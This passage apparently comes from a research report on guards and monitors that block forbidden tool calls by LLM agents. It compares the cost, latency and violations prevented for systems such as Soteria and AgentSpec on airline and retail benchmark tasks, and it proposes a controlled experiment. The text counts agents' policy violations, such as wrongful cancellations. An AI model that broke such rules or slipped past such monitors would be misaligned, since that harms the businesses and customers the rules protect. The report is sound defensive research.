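| Retail | $0.37 | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $8.36 | $0.43 | $2.32 |

A cheaper model with a guard can be a better buy than a stronger model without one. Haiku with Soteria completed 70 percent of the airline tasks without violations at 13 cents a task, compared with 52 percent at 32 cents a task for unguarded Opus.

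Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much a violation costs. On the airline tasks, Soteria added about 48 cents per task for Opus and prevented 11 violations in 50 tasks, or about $2.20 per violation prevented, even without counting the additional tasks finished. A wrongful cancellation surely costs an airline more than that, but failing to list a directory costs nothing.

Checking a formal rule takes very little time. Wang and colleagues measured 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate AgentSpec's conditions, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. These figures exclude rules that require a person's approval, where the wait could easily be longer than the rest of the task. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent performs about as well as model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, and that its delay per call is orders of magnitude shorter.

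The larger delays come from the extra work that enforcement causes. With Qwen3-32B, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports an average of 333 seconds per task without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, so most of its additional 76 seconds must have come from something else, such as retries after a blocked action or work that the unguarded agent never reached.

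When Agent-C rejected a call by prompting Qwen3-8B again from the start, instead of discarding only the faulty part of the call, the model produced about twice as many tokens on the airline tasks, and violation-free success fell from 39 to 37 percent.

Soteria's planning adds a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each turn, depending on the model, and up to 8 seconds in the slowest 1 percent of turns. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, its monitor cut the median step time from 2.5 seconds to about 1 second because the agent spent less time recovering from its own errors. MENTOR's labelling model costs at most 1.2 cents per task.

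### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing studies change several things at once. A better one would keep the model, the tasks, the rules and any library of procedures the same, and vary only the enforcement:

1. The agent has the written policy and no guard.
2. A monitor blocks forbidden calls without giving a reason.
3. The monitor also names the broken rule.
4. The monitor also suggests a permitted next call.
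5. The agent has a verified plan and no monitor.
6. The agent has the plan and the monitor from condition 4.

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the verifier tax by itself. The next two would show how much of the tax an explanation or a suggestion recovers. The last two would separate the effect of planning from that of blocking. Repeating the experiment with half the rules would show whether the tax grows with the number of rules.

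When scoring agents, researchers should report utility without deducting for violations and use corrected answer keys. A second team should write its own formulas from the policy, to be used only for scoring, so that researchers can detect violations of rules missing from the agent's monitor. People who know the business should also rate how much harm each violation would do.

Sample size is the main practical obstacle. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 60 percent, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a loss like the robot's 4 points would be too small to detect. Detecting a 5-point loss with 80 percent power takes roughly 1,500 independent runs in each condition, or fewer if the analysis compares the same tasks across conditions. τ²-bench's airline and retail domains together have only 164 tasks, and repeating a task provides less information than adding a new one. Money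 is less of a problem, since 9,000 runs would cost between about $3,000 and $7,000 at the airline prices for Opus.
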